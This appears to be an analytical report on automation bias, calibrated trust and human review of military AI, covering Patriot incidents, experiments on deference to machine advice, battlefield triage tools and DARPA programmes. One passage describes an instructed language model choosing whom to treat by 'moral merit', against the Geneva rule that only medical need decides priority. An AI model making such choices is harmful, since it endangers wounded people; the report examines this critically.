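Suppose software and an operator each classify 100 vehicles in clear weather and 100 in dust. The software gets 95 right in clear weather but only 60 in dust. The operator, who can ask a scout, gets 85 right in clear weather and 75 in dust.

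| What the operator does | Right in clear weather | Right in dust | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software (over-trust in dust) | 95 | 60 | 155 |
| Always follows her own judgement (under-trust in clear weather) | 85 | 75 | 160 |
| Follows the software in clear weather and herself in dust | 95 | 75 | 170 |

The third operator differs from the others in knowing when dust makes the software unreliable, not in how much she trusts it overall. She couldn't have learned this from an average accuracy figure of 77.5 per cent or from advice to "stay critical".

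Operators learn this slowly from personal experience. The operator in the European Defence Agency's story is using her new drone in the field for the third time. She could learn little from even three hits in a row, because a drone that hits only 60 per cent of the time would do this about one time in five. The agency suggests that the drone should instead show its operator its estimated chance of success in the current conditions.

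Organisations can also misjudge how far to trust automation. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. Hawley says a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that, so Patriot was effectively out of the war, although there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Commanders had gone from trusting the automation too much to hardly using it within two weeks.

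### What the guidance asks for

The AutoPractices Project gives the most detailed list of what to teach. In its toolkit, the project recommends that forces continuously train people to cross-check outputs, show them blind spots and unusual cases, and teach them what to do when a system fails. The training also covers over-trust, under-trust and how networked machines affect one another. The project considers this training particularly vital for senior decision-makers, and also recommends it for developers, testers and politicians.

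The toolkit also calls for simulations that include ambiguous cases and outright failures. In 2004, the Defense Science Board similarly recommended that Patriot crews practise on confusing scenarios with events they had not been briefed on. The draft requirements from NATO's HFM-330 group simply assume a trained user.

This guidance is sensible, but the toolkit says the precise measures depend on an organisation's resources, so a training officer still has to decide how many hours a drone operator needs and what counts as passing. A simulator exam with a hidden sensor fault would test whether operators understand the system. A lecture on automation bias followed by a signature would be much cheaper and would satisfy a loosely written requirement equally well.

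### Whether training improves decisions

The toolkit records what 49 specialists described as good practice in surveys, interviews and workshops. They may well be right, but their agreement isn't evidence that trained operators make fewer mistakes.

Patriot provides some evidence about training, most of it discouraging. In 2006, the Army tested a major software upgrade meant to fix many of the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley's team watched the crews prepare. The crews completed the scheduled training events without reaching the required performance, and during the test they still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. Training records can therefore show that crews have completed their courses when they aren't ready. The test doesn't show that good training fails, because Hawley thought these crews had been trained poorly.

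The Army has since changed its Patriot training so that trainees practise with incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 the courses were not much longer, and Hawley considered them too short for such a complex job. An absence of similar incidents after 2003 would be weak evidence that the new training works, because the Air Force kept control over Patriot's shots.

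A better test would give some crews the new training and others the old, then run both groups through the same simulated attacks. Researchers would have to count the missiles that got through as well as the friendly aircraft shot down. Otherwise, a course that simply made crews afraid to fire would look like a success.

### When an update outdates the training

Software upgrades can make previously adequate training inadequate. The Army's evaluators concluded that the 2006 Patriot upgrade required more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for. So although the upgrade improved Patriot, it might have left crews less able to use it. According to Hawley, the request to release the upgrade mostly ignored these findings.

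In 2017 the Navy destroyer *John McCain* collided with an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software, as *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts. In its review, the Navy noted that designers tend to add automation without considering how it affects people trained on older equipment.

In civil aviation, Boeing added software to its 737 Max that could push the plane's nose down, but didn't explain it well to pilots. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing assumed they would.

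AI may make such changes more frequent, because engineers can retrain a model without altering anything the operator sees. CSET suggests that organisations may need to make users requalify, and the AutoPractices toolkit recommends updating training whenever the system changes. This could take a lot of time. If a force had 300 operators and a supplier updated the software every two months, one day of retraining per operator for each update would add up to 1,800 working days a year.

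Operators would need less training if full retraining were reserved for updates that change something they rely on. Testers could run the old and new versions on the same images and show operators the cases where the results differ. An operator who learned that the new version no longer confuses tractors with tanks, but now misses tanks under camouflage nets, could adjust her reliance on it within a few minutes. The force would have to hold back each update until testers had made this comparison.

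### Skills that fade

Automation also gives operators less practice at doing tasks themselves. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and it crashed. CSET reports a concern that pilots had become too dependent on automation to fly well without it, though many confusing warnings also made it hard for the crew to understand what was happening. The accident is therefore consistent with skill fade but does not prove it.

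Military operators may get even less practice. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Iraq, the coalition had roughly 60 Patriot units but faced only nine missiles in 30 days, so most units had little or nothing to practise on.

The AutoPractices toolkit treats regular cross-checking as a safeguard against losing skills. Forces could go further and have analysts classify some images before they see the software's answer. An analyst who handled 200 images a day and classified ten of them this way would get daily practice with little extra time. Her supervisor could also see from the results whether her unaided accuracy was falling. Air-defence crews can't practise this way with real missiles, so they need simulators.

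Hawley doubts that practice can solve the whole problem. After 35 years with Patriot, he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and he thinks it may be unreasonable to expect people to do it reliably. If he is right, a force that wants fewer mistaken shots should also restrict where it uses automatic mode, starting with airspace full of its own aircraft.

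## How well people judge machine advice

Hawley's doubt that people can reliably supervise a nearly autonomous system comes from 35 years of experience with one weapon. Other researchers have tried to measure the problem in experiments. They ask people to make a decision, show them advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often the participants follow it.

### Relying too much and too little

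Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when they fired at the Tornado that their computer had labelled a missile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Central Command staff may have made this error before the strike on the school in Minab, when they reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information.

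Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable. It can also be deadly, as when a crew dismisses a correct warning of an incoming missile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the *Vincennes* as an example, because the ship's Aegis system had correct information about the airliner. The example is debatable, since the crew seem to have misread the system rather than distrusted it.

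Bias means relying on the machine more than its reliability justifies. A wrong decision alone doesn't show bias, because an operator who sensibly follows software that is more reliable than she is will still repeat its mistakes. To measure bias, researchers need to know how good the advice was and what the person could have known about it.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one of the largest experiments on the subject, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and some of its features hidden. In most rounds they then received a second opinion, supposedly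 from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether this advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice would have matched their first answer about half the time, leaving them no reason to change it. They may therefore have changed their answer as often as 46 per cent of the time when the advice contradicted them.

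Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how experience with AI affects whether people switch their answers. After advice from the algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more experience and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

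The drop at the top of the scale is the least certain part of the curve because it depends on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index of AI background, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

It is also hard to say how much of the switching was a mistake. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an algorithm that, as far as she knows, has had "extensive testing and training". Trained analysts should have more reason to trust their own judgment, so they may switch less often than this sample of the general public did.

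### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a picture guide.

The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. In only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds if the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent if its testing was unfinished. For the public, the two rates were almost the same.

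Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably inflated. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. They counted 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer when the algorithm agreed would count as having rejected good advice.

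The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often doesn't have this problem, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military and AI training helped, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct when practising, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They followed wrong advice only 20 times in total, so the exact rate is uncertain.

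West Point cadets are a better guide to military behaviour than the public, but they are still students, and those in the study had volunteered for a 12-minute survey. Their time limit of 7 to 10 seconds was shorter than the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think that report was probably wrong. However, the cadets were not under fire, and their mistakes could not kill anyone.

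### A robot that guessed

People deferred to the machine more often in a drone strike simulation reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but it told participants only that it could make mistakes.

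When the robot disagreed with their identification, 135 people in a university sample reversed it 58 per cent of the time, and 423 people online did so 67 per cent of the time. In the university sample, 72 per cent of first answers were right, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

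Participants never learned whether they had been right, and they had little chance to work out in 12 rounds that the robot was guessing. If their errors were unrelated, even a robot that was right 95 per cent of the time would have had about a one-in-eight chance of disagreeing with a typical participant in at least six of the 12 rounds. Following the robot was therefore less foolish than the results suggest. The lack of feedback is fairly realistic, though, because an analyst who approves strikes may also never learn what was in the building.

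The people who changed their minds had been less confident initially. In the university sample, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not change their minds. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people reversed 68 per cent of their identifications with a talking humanoid and 65 per cent with a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box.

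An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that claims about automation bias in targeting often have no evidence behind them. It reports an experiment that its author ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, in which participants approved strikes more readily on the word of a human intelligence officer than on the output of a decision support system.

These results are compatible. A person may distrust software in general but defer to it when she is unsure and it contradicts her. Reluctance to approve strikes also doesn't mean that an operator can spot the bad ones. An officer who rejects a third of recommendations at random will reject about the same share of correct and mistaken ones.

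None of these experiments tested serving analysts on their own equipment. The aircraft and drone experiments used simple choices between friend and enemy, or enemy and civilian, and neither used a language model. A language model can produce arguments for its answer and replies to objections, which might make a wrong answer more persuasive or give the reviewer more to check. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

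### What an independent reviewer adds

An invented example shows how much the quality of a review matters. Software scans 10,000 objects, of which 200 (2 per cent) are valid targets. It correctly flags 180 of the valid targets (90 per cent) and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800 objects (5 per cent). Only 180 of its 670 flags, or 27 per cent, are right.

One reviewer makes up her own mind about each flag. She rejects 80 per cent of the false flags and keeps 95 per cent of the true ones. Another mostly trusts the software, so she rejects only 20 per cent of the false flags and keeps 98 per cent of the true ones.

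| | True flags approved | False flags approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Independent reviewer | 171 | 98 | 64% |
| Deferential reviewer | 176 | 392 | 31% |

Both reviewers look at all 670 flags, and a log would record a human decision on each one. But the independent reviewer prevents 392 mistaken approvals, while the deferential one prevents 98. A reviewer therefore adds very little protection unless she judges independently. Even the independent reviewer isn't enough by herself, since more than a third of the targets she approves are still wrong.

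A reviewer's independence also depends on what she can see. If a blurred image makes a tractor look like a tank, a sceptical reviewer who has only that image may make the same mistake as the software. She needs evidence the software didn't use, such as data from a second sensor or a scout's report. Neither reviewer can find the 20 valid targets that the software missed, because it never shows them to her. Similarly, if the software flagged schools and hospitals near a target, she wouldn't be shown the ones it missed.

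### Catching false matches between faces

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how many false matches people reject in a civilian task. They tested 801 untrained volunteers on errors from four commercial face recognition programs. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs of faces. Nine pairs showed different people whom a program had wrongly matched, and three showed the same person twice. The volunteers had no time limit and did not know what the program had decided.

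Reviewers recognised 91.5 per cent of the false matches from the loosest security setting and 79 per cent of those from the strictest. A stricter setting produces far fewer false matches, but the ones that remain are between people who look very alike. Better software can therefore make the reviewer's job harder. It may also make reviewers less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

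The volunteers were also too suspicious, and failed to recognise a third of the true matches. If the reviewer in the invented example rejected 79 per cent of false flags but kept only 67 per cent of true ones, 54 per cent of her approvals would be right, and she would reject 59 of the 180 valid targets. A targeting office might accept missing that many valid targets in order to protect civilians, but the same error rate would be disastrous for a crew defending a base against missiles.

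These results show that the volunteers could catch a program's mistakes. This counts against the claim in the workshop materials for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), where the researchers told participants that people are not able to increase the accuracy of AI systems. However, if most of the program's matches were correct, the volunteers' false rejections might cancel out the benefit. Three quarters of the pairs they saw were false matches, and a border guard who sees almost nothing but true matches might look less carefully.

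The share of false matches that fooled the volunteers varied almost twofold between the four programs, even though their accuracy was similar. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference, so Edakoth and colleagues want evaluations to measure how well people and software perform together.

### Tests of the usual remedies

Showing reviewers the software's reasons is a popular remedy, but the evidence that it helps them spot mistakes is mixed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation such as "hot engine, metal body" could fit a tractor as well as a tank. A reviewer would learn more from a warning that the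 image is seven years old, because that gives her something to check.

Information about reliability influences people. In the nine-country experiment, telling participants that the algorithm had been extensively tested raised the rate at which they switched by 1.7 percentage points, and among the cadets it almost doubled the rate. But the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so these experiments can't show that such labels improve decisions, only that an undeserved label would mislead the people who pay most attention to it. The effect of showing a confidence score for each target would need to be tested separately.

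Forced pauses have some experimental support, though from a task very different from war. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced people's overtrust in software that helped them plan healthy meals by making them think more analytically. A program could, for example, make users think for a while before showing its recommendation, or show it only if they ask. A targeting office planning next week's strikes would have time for this, but a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile would not.

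Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's advice should make them more independent. The aircraft and drone experiments all did this, and many participants still abandoned correct answers after seeing the advice. None of the experiments included a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how many errors the method prevents. The method does leave a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice, which an inquiry could use.

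Edakoth and colleagues went further and hid the machine's answer completely. They also cite studies in which people and face recognition software judged the same pairs of faces separately, and combining the two judgements gave better results. But software can still influence a reviewer after it is switched off. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has used a program for a year may therefore repeat some of its mistakes in a blind review, so a force might need reviewers who have never used it.

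None of these experiments tested a second reviewer. In the invented example, 64 per cent of the approved flags are right. If a second, equally skilled person judged those flags without knowing the first reviewer's decisions, the share of approved flags that are right would rise to 89 per cent. If she saw her colleague's approval and simply agreed, it would stay at 64. The real figure would probably fall in between, because two people looking at the same poor image tend to make some of the same mistakes.

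The Cipher Brief recommends capping the number of priority alerts each person receives and treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning. This would catch some cases where human control is only nominal, but an approval rate means little unless we also know how accurate the flags are. In the invented example, the independent reviewer approves 40 per cent of the flags and the deferential one 85 per cent. If the software improved until 95 per cent of its flags were right, even the independent reviewer would approve 91 per cent of them. A clearer measure would be the number of known mistakes each reviewer catches in training.

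### Machines and tired or frightened soldiers

Another argument for military AI is that software may judge better than the people it advises because it doesn't get tired, scared or angry. A soldier who hasn't slept for two days, or has just seen a friend die, may shoot at a shape that a machine would correctly identify as a child with a stick. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* warns that armed forces tend to embrace an idealised version of this argument, in which AI is scientifically neutral and frees their decisions from human bias. But people still choose the data and set the thresholds, so software can repeat their mistakes in every case it handles.

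The best recent evidence in favour of machines comes from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, which compare how people plan and direct air operations with and without AI tools. In the first experiment, teams with software decided seven times faster and the software's errors were "on par with human error", according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes a later round that included Canada and Britain. In that round, the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best program's plans viable and tactically valid, according to Breaking Defense (2026). People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48 per cent of those met the standard.

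These differences are large, but they are between the best of several programs and the human planners as a group, and the Air Force evaluated its own experiment. The planners' task was also quite different from deciding whether a person is a civilian. In Pentagon data published in 2024, human analysts did much better than Maven at recognising objects. With faces, the commercial programs that Edakoth and colleagues tested missed at most 1 per cent of true matches, far fewer than the volunteers did, although the volunteers saw only the hardest pairs. Whether machines or people make fewer errors therefore depends on the task and the conditions.

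None of this evidence directly tests the claim about tired or frightened soldiers. Holbrook and colleagues say that their drone task was not particularly stressful. Participants in it were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, a tendency that might protect civilians. Software will have this caution only if its designers build it in. But a soldier under fire may lose it, as supporters of the machines expect. Researchers could test this by showing the same images to rested soldiers, sleep-deprived soldiers and the software, and counting how often each mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

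Even if the software did better in that comparison, a human reviewer could still improve the result if her mistakes were different from the software's. The volunteers did this when they caught most of the programs' false matches. But a soldier too exhausted to identify a target is probably also too exhausted to check the software's answer, so someone rested should review it if the decision can wait.

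## AI in military healthcare

A combat medic may be as exhausted as the soldiers she treats, and she often can't hand a decision to someone who is rested. After an ambush, she might have eight casualties, one bag of supplies and no helicopter until dark. A civilian ambulance crew at a bad crash can usually call for more ambulances, but a military unit may have to carry its wounded, and moving one casualty can take four other soldiers, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*.

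The medic therefore has to do triage, or sort patients by who needs care first. DARPA's *Transforming Combat Casualty Care* states that today's methods can't reliably predict this. The review *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management* reports a similar problem in civilian care, where guideline-based tools class 10 to 35 per cent of severely injured patients as less urgent than they are. AI software could improve on these tools even if it still made many mistakes.

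Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can give one wounded person priority over another, so a triage program, unlike one that ranks targets, can't take military value into account. A badly wounded enemy prisoner must be treated before a lightly wounded colonel, even if the commander needs the colonel back.

### A bleeding-risk score

Haemorrhage is the leading cause of preventable death on the battlefield, according to HJF, a foundation that supports military medical research. The US Army has developed an Android app, APPRAISE-HRI, to help medics find the casualties most likely to be bleeding, including those bleeding internally.

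The app receives heart rate and two blood pressure readings from a monitor strapped to the patient. Every minute it outputs one of three risk levels: low (I), average (II) or high (III). The medic decides what to do. *APPRAISE-HRI* (2023) reports that the developers built the algorithm with data from 1,659 trauma patients, of whom 198 had haemorrhages. They then tested it on 5,895 more. The results are in the summary for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which the consultancy Innolitics has put online. The last two columns below are calculated from those results.

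| Risk level | Patients with haemorrhage | Other patients | Share with haemorrhage | Share if 30% of casualties had haemorrhages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low) | 25 | 1,347 | 2% | 7% |
| II (average) | 257 | 3,631 | 7% | 23% |
| III (high) | 261 | 374 | 41% | 75% |

The study's main measure was the likelihood ratio, which compares how common a result is among bleeding patients with how common it is among the rest. Level III was 6.88 times as common among bleeding patients and level I was 0.18 times as common, so the app clearly separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

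It still put fewer than half of the 543 patients with haemorrhages in level III. A medic who evacuated only level III patients would have left behind the other 282, most of them labelled "average".

As with the tank detector in the farming valley, the chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common real cases are. In the study, 9 per cent of patients had haemorrhages. After an explosion the figure might be 30 per cent, or odds of 0.43 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 6.88, the likelihood ratio for level III, gives 2.95 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance of haemorrhage. The risk at level I would also rise, from 2 to 7 per cent, making a "low" result less reassuring.

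This calculation assumes that the app works as well on soldiers hit by bullets and fragments as it did on the patients in the study. The summary reports consistent results across subgroups, except that the app did worse at identifying haemorrhage in patients with penetrating wounds. The developers attribute this mainly to the small number of such patients. Penetrating wounds are common in combat, so this is an important gap.

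Vital signs can also mislead. Pain and fear raise the heart rate, and a fit young soldier may keep a normal blood pressure until he has lost a lot of blood. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, a 2026 review, describes a measure based on the shape of the pulse wave that can detect trouble earlier than vital signs do. It also covers 25 machine-learning models for predicting bleeding or transfusion. Many performed well, but most had not been validated on data from outside the group that built them, whereas APPRAISE-HRI has been.

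The FDA cleared the app in April 2024 as a Class II device, its middle category of risk. This kind of clearance requires a developer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Army had run the algorithm on vital signs from past patients, and no medic had used its output to treat them, so the study can't show whether medics with the app save more lives. A separate usability study found that Army medics could read the output correctly. According to the U.S. Army's *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties*, the clearance lets the Army license the app for military use, which comes before issuing it to every medic.

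### The DARPA Triage Challenge

An app on a monitor can help only after someone has found the casualty and attached the monitor. DARPA's three-year Triage Challenge, which ended in November 2026, tried to automate some of that earlier work, with one contest for robots and another for algorithms that interpret patient data.

DARPA's *Data Competition* required programs to predict from a stream of medical signals which life-saving interventions, such as a tourniquet or a transfusion, each patient would soon receive. The organisers added noise and cut off some sensors to imitate battlefield conditions. In the 2025 round, the programs ran once with detailed health records, once with basic records and once with vital signs alone. The top team scored 25.87, 25.99 and 25.53 respectively. The prize-winning team's score fell slightly further, from 26.40 to 24.40. These results are encouraging for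 medics, who rarely have records for patients they don't know.

However, the organisers compared each prediction with the treatment that clinicians had given. If one hospital's doctors put in breathing tubes too readily, a program could earn points by predicting that they would do it again. A high score shows that a program predicts clinicians' decisions well, which is useful only where those decisions were right.

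In the other contest, drones and ground robots searched for actors and manikins representing casualties. The final included a stage in which robots worked with medics. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, half the score for that stage depended on how quickly and accurately the machines found and sorted casualties. Another 30 per cent depended on evacuation decisions, and 20 per cent on how many severely injured casualties the medics treated before they "died".

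The University of Maryland's RoboScout team won a $1.5 million DARPA triage prize. The team's drones and robot dogs use cameras, radar and microphones to look for wounds, blood loss and breathing problems (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*). Medics see each casualty as a coloured pin on a tablet map and decide where to go first.

In a DARPA contest, robots and medics working together found every casualty, while medics alone found about half, according to UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, a Ukrainian summary of an Ars Technica report. The combined team also spotted three casualties who seemed stable but were deteriorating from simulated internal bleeding. This is good evidence that robots can help medics find people, but weaker evidence about diagnosis. The teams had trained their models mostly in simulated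 conditions, and DARPA's programme manager said the models still needed testing on data from real trauma patients.

People also did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. The winning Maryland team controlled its machines by hand for nearly 40 per cent of each run. DARPA gave a 15-point bonus to teams whose machines worked on their own for at least 60 per cent of the time, so the Maryland team seems to have used almost all the manual control it could without losing the bonus.

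Robots fail most predictably with casualties unlike those in their training data. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, the team's lead drone engineer gives the examples of people half-buried in rubble or missing a limb. The robots might not mark such a person with a pin, and a medic hurrying from one pin to the next could walk past them. Researchers who study automation bias call this an error of omission.

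Sensors can also contradict one another. A camera may detect no chest movement under body armour while a microphone picks up the same man talking. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes a program that combines such signals using probabilities that medical experts supplied. In field scenarios from the Challenge, it sorted casualties more accurately than separate detectors. An earlier paper on a similar system, *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), calls for keeping a human in the loop so that the system supports expert responders rather than replacing them.

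A medic still has to examine the patient at each pin. In *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, Tucker (2026) describes watching the Maryland robots map a staged 13-vehicle pile-up before two medics went in. One medic was preparing a tourniquet for a manikin's severed arm when fake blood spurted from the manikin's thigh, and he had to change his plan within seconds, regardless of the pin's colour.

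### Two casualties and one seat

After triage, someone has to decide which casualties to evacuate first. A planning program could produce an evacuation sequence from each casualty's condition, the free seats, the distance to a surgeon and the time until the next flight. The sequence becomes wrong if a patient deteriorates or a helicopter turns back, so a person has to keep revising it.

Medics also have to share out supplies while casualties wait. *AI algorithm for personalized resource allocation and treatment of hemorrhage casualties* (Jin, Frock and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that used ten minutes of vital signs to predict how patients would respond over the next hour to different amounts of resuscitation fluid, then chose the best way to divide a limited supply. But the patients were synthetic, generated by a model of the heart and lungs, so errors in that model could carry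 over into the program's advice.

Driverless vehicles could provide more seats for casualties. In November 2026 the US Army tested some in Hawaii for carrying supplies and casualties. MeriTalk reports that evaluators found some lacked mobility or were too top-heavy to be stable. Casualties, unlike supplies, also need care on the way, and if a casualty's airway closes in a vehicle with no medic aboard, nobody can open it.

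Suppose a helicopter has one free seat for two casualties, and the next flight is in two hours. One is an allied sergeant who has fallen from a truck. His arm is broken and he is in great pain, but his belly is soft. The app puts him at level III. The other is an enemy prisoner with a fragment wound in the abdomen. He is pale and his belly is rigid, but the app puts him at level II. Based on the app's levels alone, the sergeant should get the seat.

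The medic has already examined both men. She can combine her own estimates with the app's likelihood ratios, as in the calculation for the explosion.

| | Allied sergeant | Enemy prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of haemorrhage, from her examination | 10% | 60% |
| App's risk level | III | II |
| Chance of haemorrhage after adding the score | 43% | 51% |
| Chance of survival if he flies now | 95% | 80% |
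| Chance of survival if he waits | 85% | 45% |
| Gain from the seat | 10 points | 35 points |

The score raises her concern about the sergeant considerably, and she should examine him again. But the prisoner is still slightly more likely to be bleeding. These figures are rough because her examination and the app both use the pulse, so she may be counting some evidence twice. The app also has a weaker record with penetrating wounds, so the prisoner's "average" score should not reassure her much.

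The app contributes nothing after the third row. It doesn't estimate survival, and it has no information about the next flight or what the medic can treat on the ground. She judges that the prisoner needs a surgeon soon and that she can keep the sergeant alive for two hours, so she gives the prisoner the seat. His nationality plays no part in the decision. If the sergeant's belly hardens before take-off, she has to reconsider.

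No medic under fire would fill in such a table. She would make the same comparison in her head, probably without numbers.

### In the Moment

The case would be harder if both men stood to gain 20 points from the seat. Two experienced surgeons might then choose differently without either making a medical error. For decisions like this one, another DARPA programme, In the Moment, tries to make an algorithm choose as a trusted human would, in the hope that people will be willing to delegate to it when there are more casualties than the available experts can handle.

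Researchers first need a way to describe the human decision-maker. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios for this purpose. Each scenario offers several answers, which the researchers linked to attributes such as risk aversion, fairness or a focus on protocol. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses six attributes, each with a high and a low version, which gives 12 possible targets.

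To align a language model, the researchers describe the target in its instructions. They then measure alignment accuracy, the share of scenarios in which the model picks the answer that fits the target. If the target is high risk aversion and the model picks the cautious answer in 40 of 50 scenarios, its accuracy is 80 per cent. The model might have been that cautious without the instructions, so the 2024 paper compares aligned models with unaligned ones. It also tests the low version of each attribute, because a model that still picks cautious answers when the target is low risk aversion isn't following the target.

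One demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025) shows that instructions can change a model's decision about whom to treat first. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. An unaligned model treated the thief first. When instructed to give high weight to moral desert, meaning what people deserve, the model treated the other person first because of their greater "moral merit".

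The second answer is correct when measured by alignment accuracy. If the two people were wounded in war, choosing that answer would break the Geneva Conventions' rule that only urgent medical reasons decide priority. A model that matches this target more closely will break the rule more often. An armed force could avoid this by excluding moral desert and applying the other attributes only where medical need is equal.

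A broader objection is that people may delegate to an algorithm because it makes decisions like theirs, whether or not those decisions are right. Suppose a medic faces 100 choices between two casualties, and a panel later finds that she was right in 80. One algorithm agrees with her in 95 cases, but it repeats 18 of her 20 mistakes and is right in only 79 cases. Another agrees with her in 82 cases, corrects 14 of her mistakes and is right in 90. If she delegates to the algorithm that decides most like her, she will choose the first, although calibrated trust would require her to choose the second.

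Supporters can reply that many triage decisions have no single correct answer, as *ALIGN* points out. In those cases, similarity may be a reasonable basis for choosing, since the alternative is to rely on the developer's values or the model's defaults. The reply doesn't apply to the 100 cases above, in which one answer was medically better. The programme's approach is therefore most convincing if developers first check a model's medical accuracy and then align it only for decisions where no answer is clearly better.

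Alignment accuracy can't show whether medics would delegate to a model, or whether patients would do better if they did. An experiment could test this by having medics choose between a similar algorithm and a more accurate one, then having a panel judge the results. Another paper from the programme, *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), applied decision-maker alignment to choosing insurance, where the consequences of a poor choice are much less urgent than in triage.

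### Notes that write themselves

Most military medicine takes place in ordinary clinics, and the AI tool now available to the most American military clinicians is a note-taker. The Defense Health Agency, which runs the US military's hospitals and clinics, calls it the Clinical AI Agent. It records the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts a note, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Rolls Out AI Medical Scribe in Clinical Care*. At Walter Reed, a military hospital, it opens inside the patient's electronic record, according to the Defense Health Agency's *AI Scribe technology for medical professionals reduces notetaking* (2026). The clinician is responsible for deciding whether the draft is accurate.

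The Defense Health Agency tried an ambient listening tool at four hospitals and clinics for six weeks in late 2025 and introduced it worldwide in 2026, according to its *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026). The agency attributes the decision to the pilot's success, and its *McChord Clinic improves healthcare experience with ambient listening technology* (2026) describes the feedback as consistently positive. But no error rate or measured time saving from the pilot seems to be public, and positive feedback doesn't show that the tool is accurate, because clinicians may not have noticed its mistakes.

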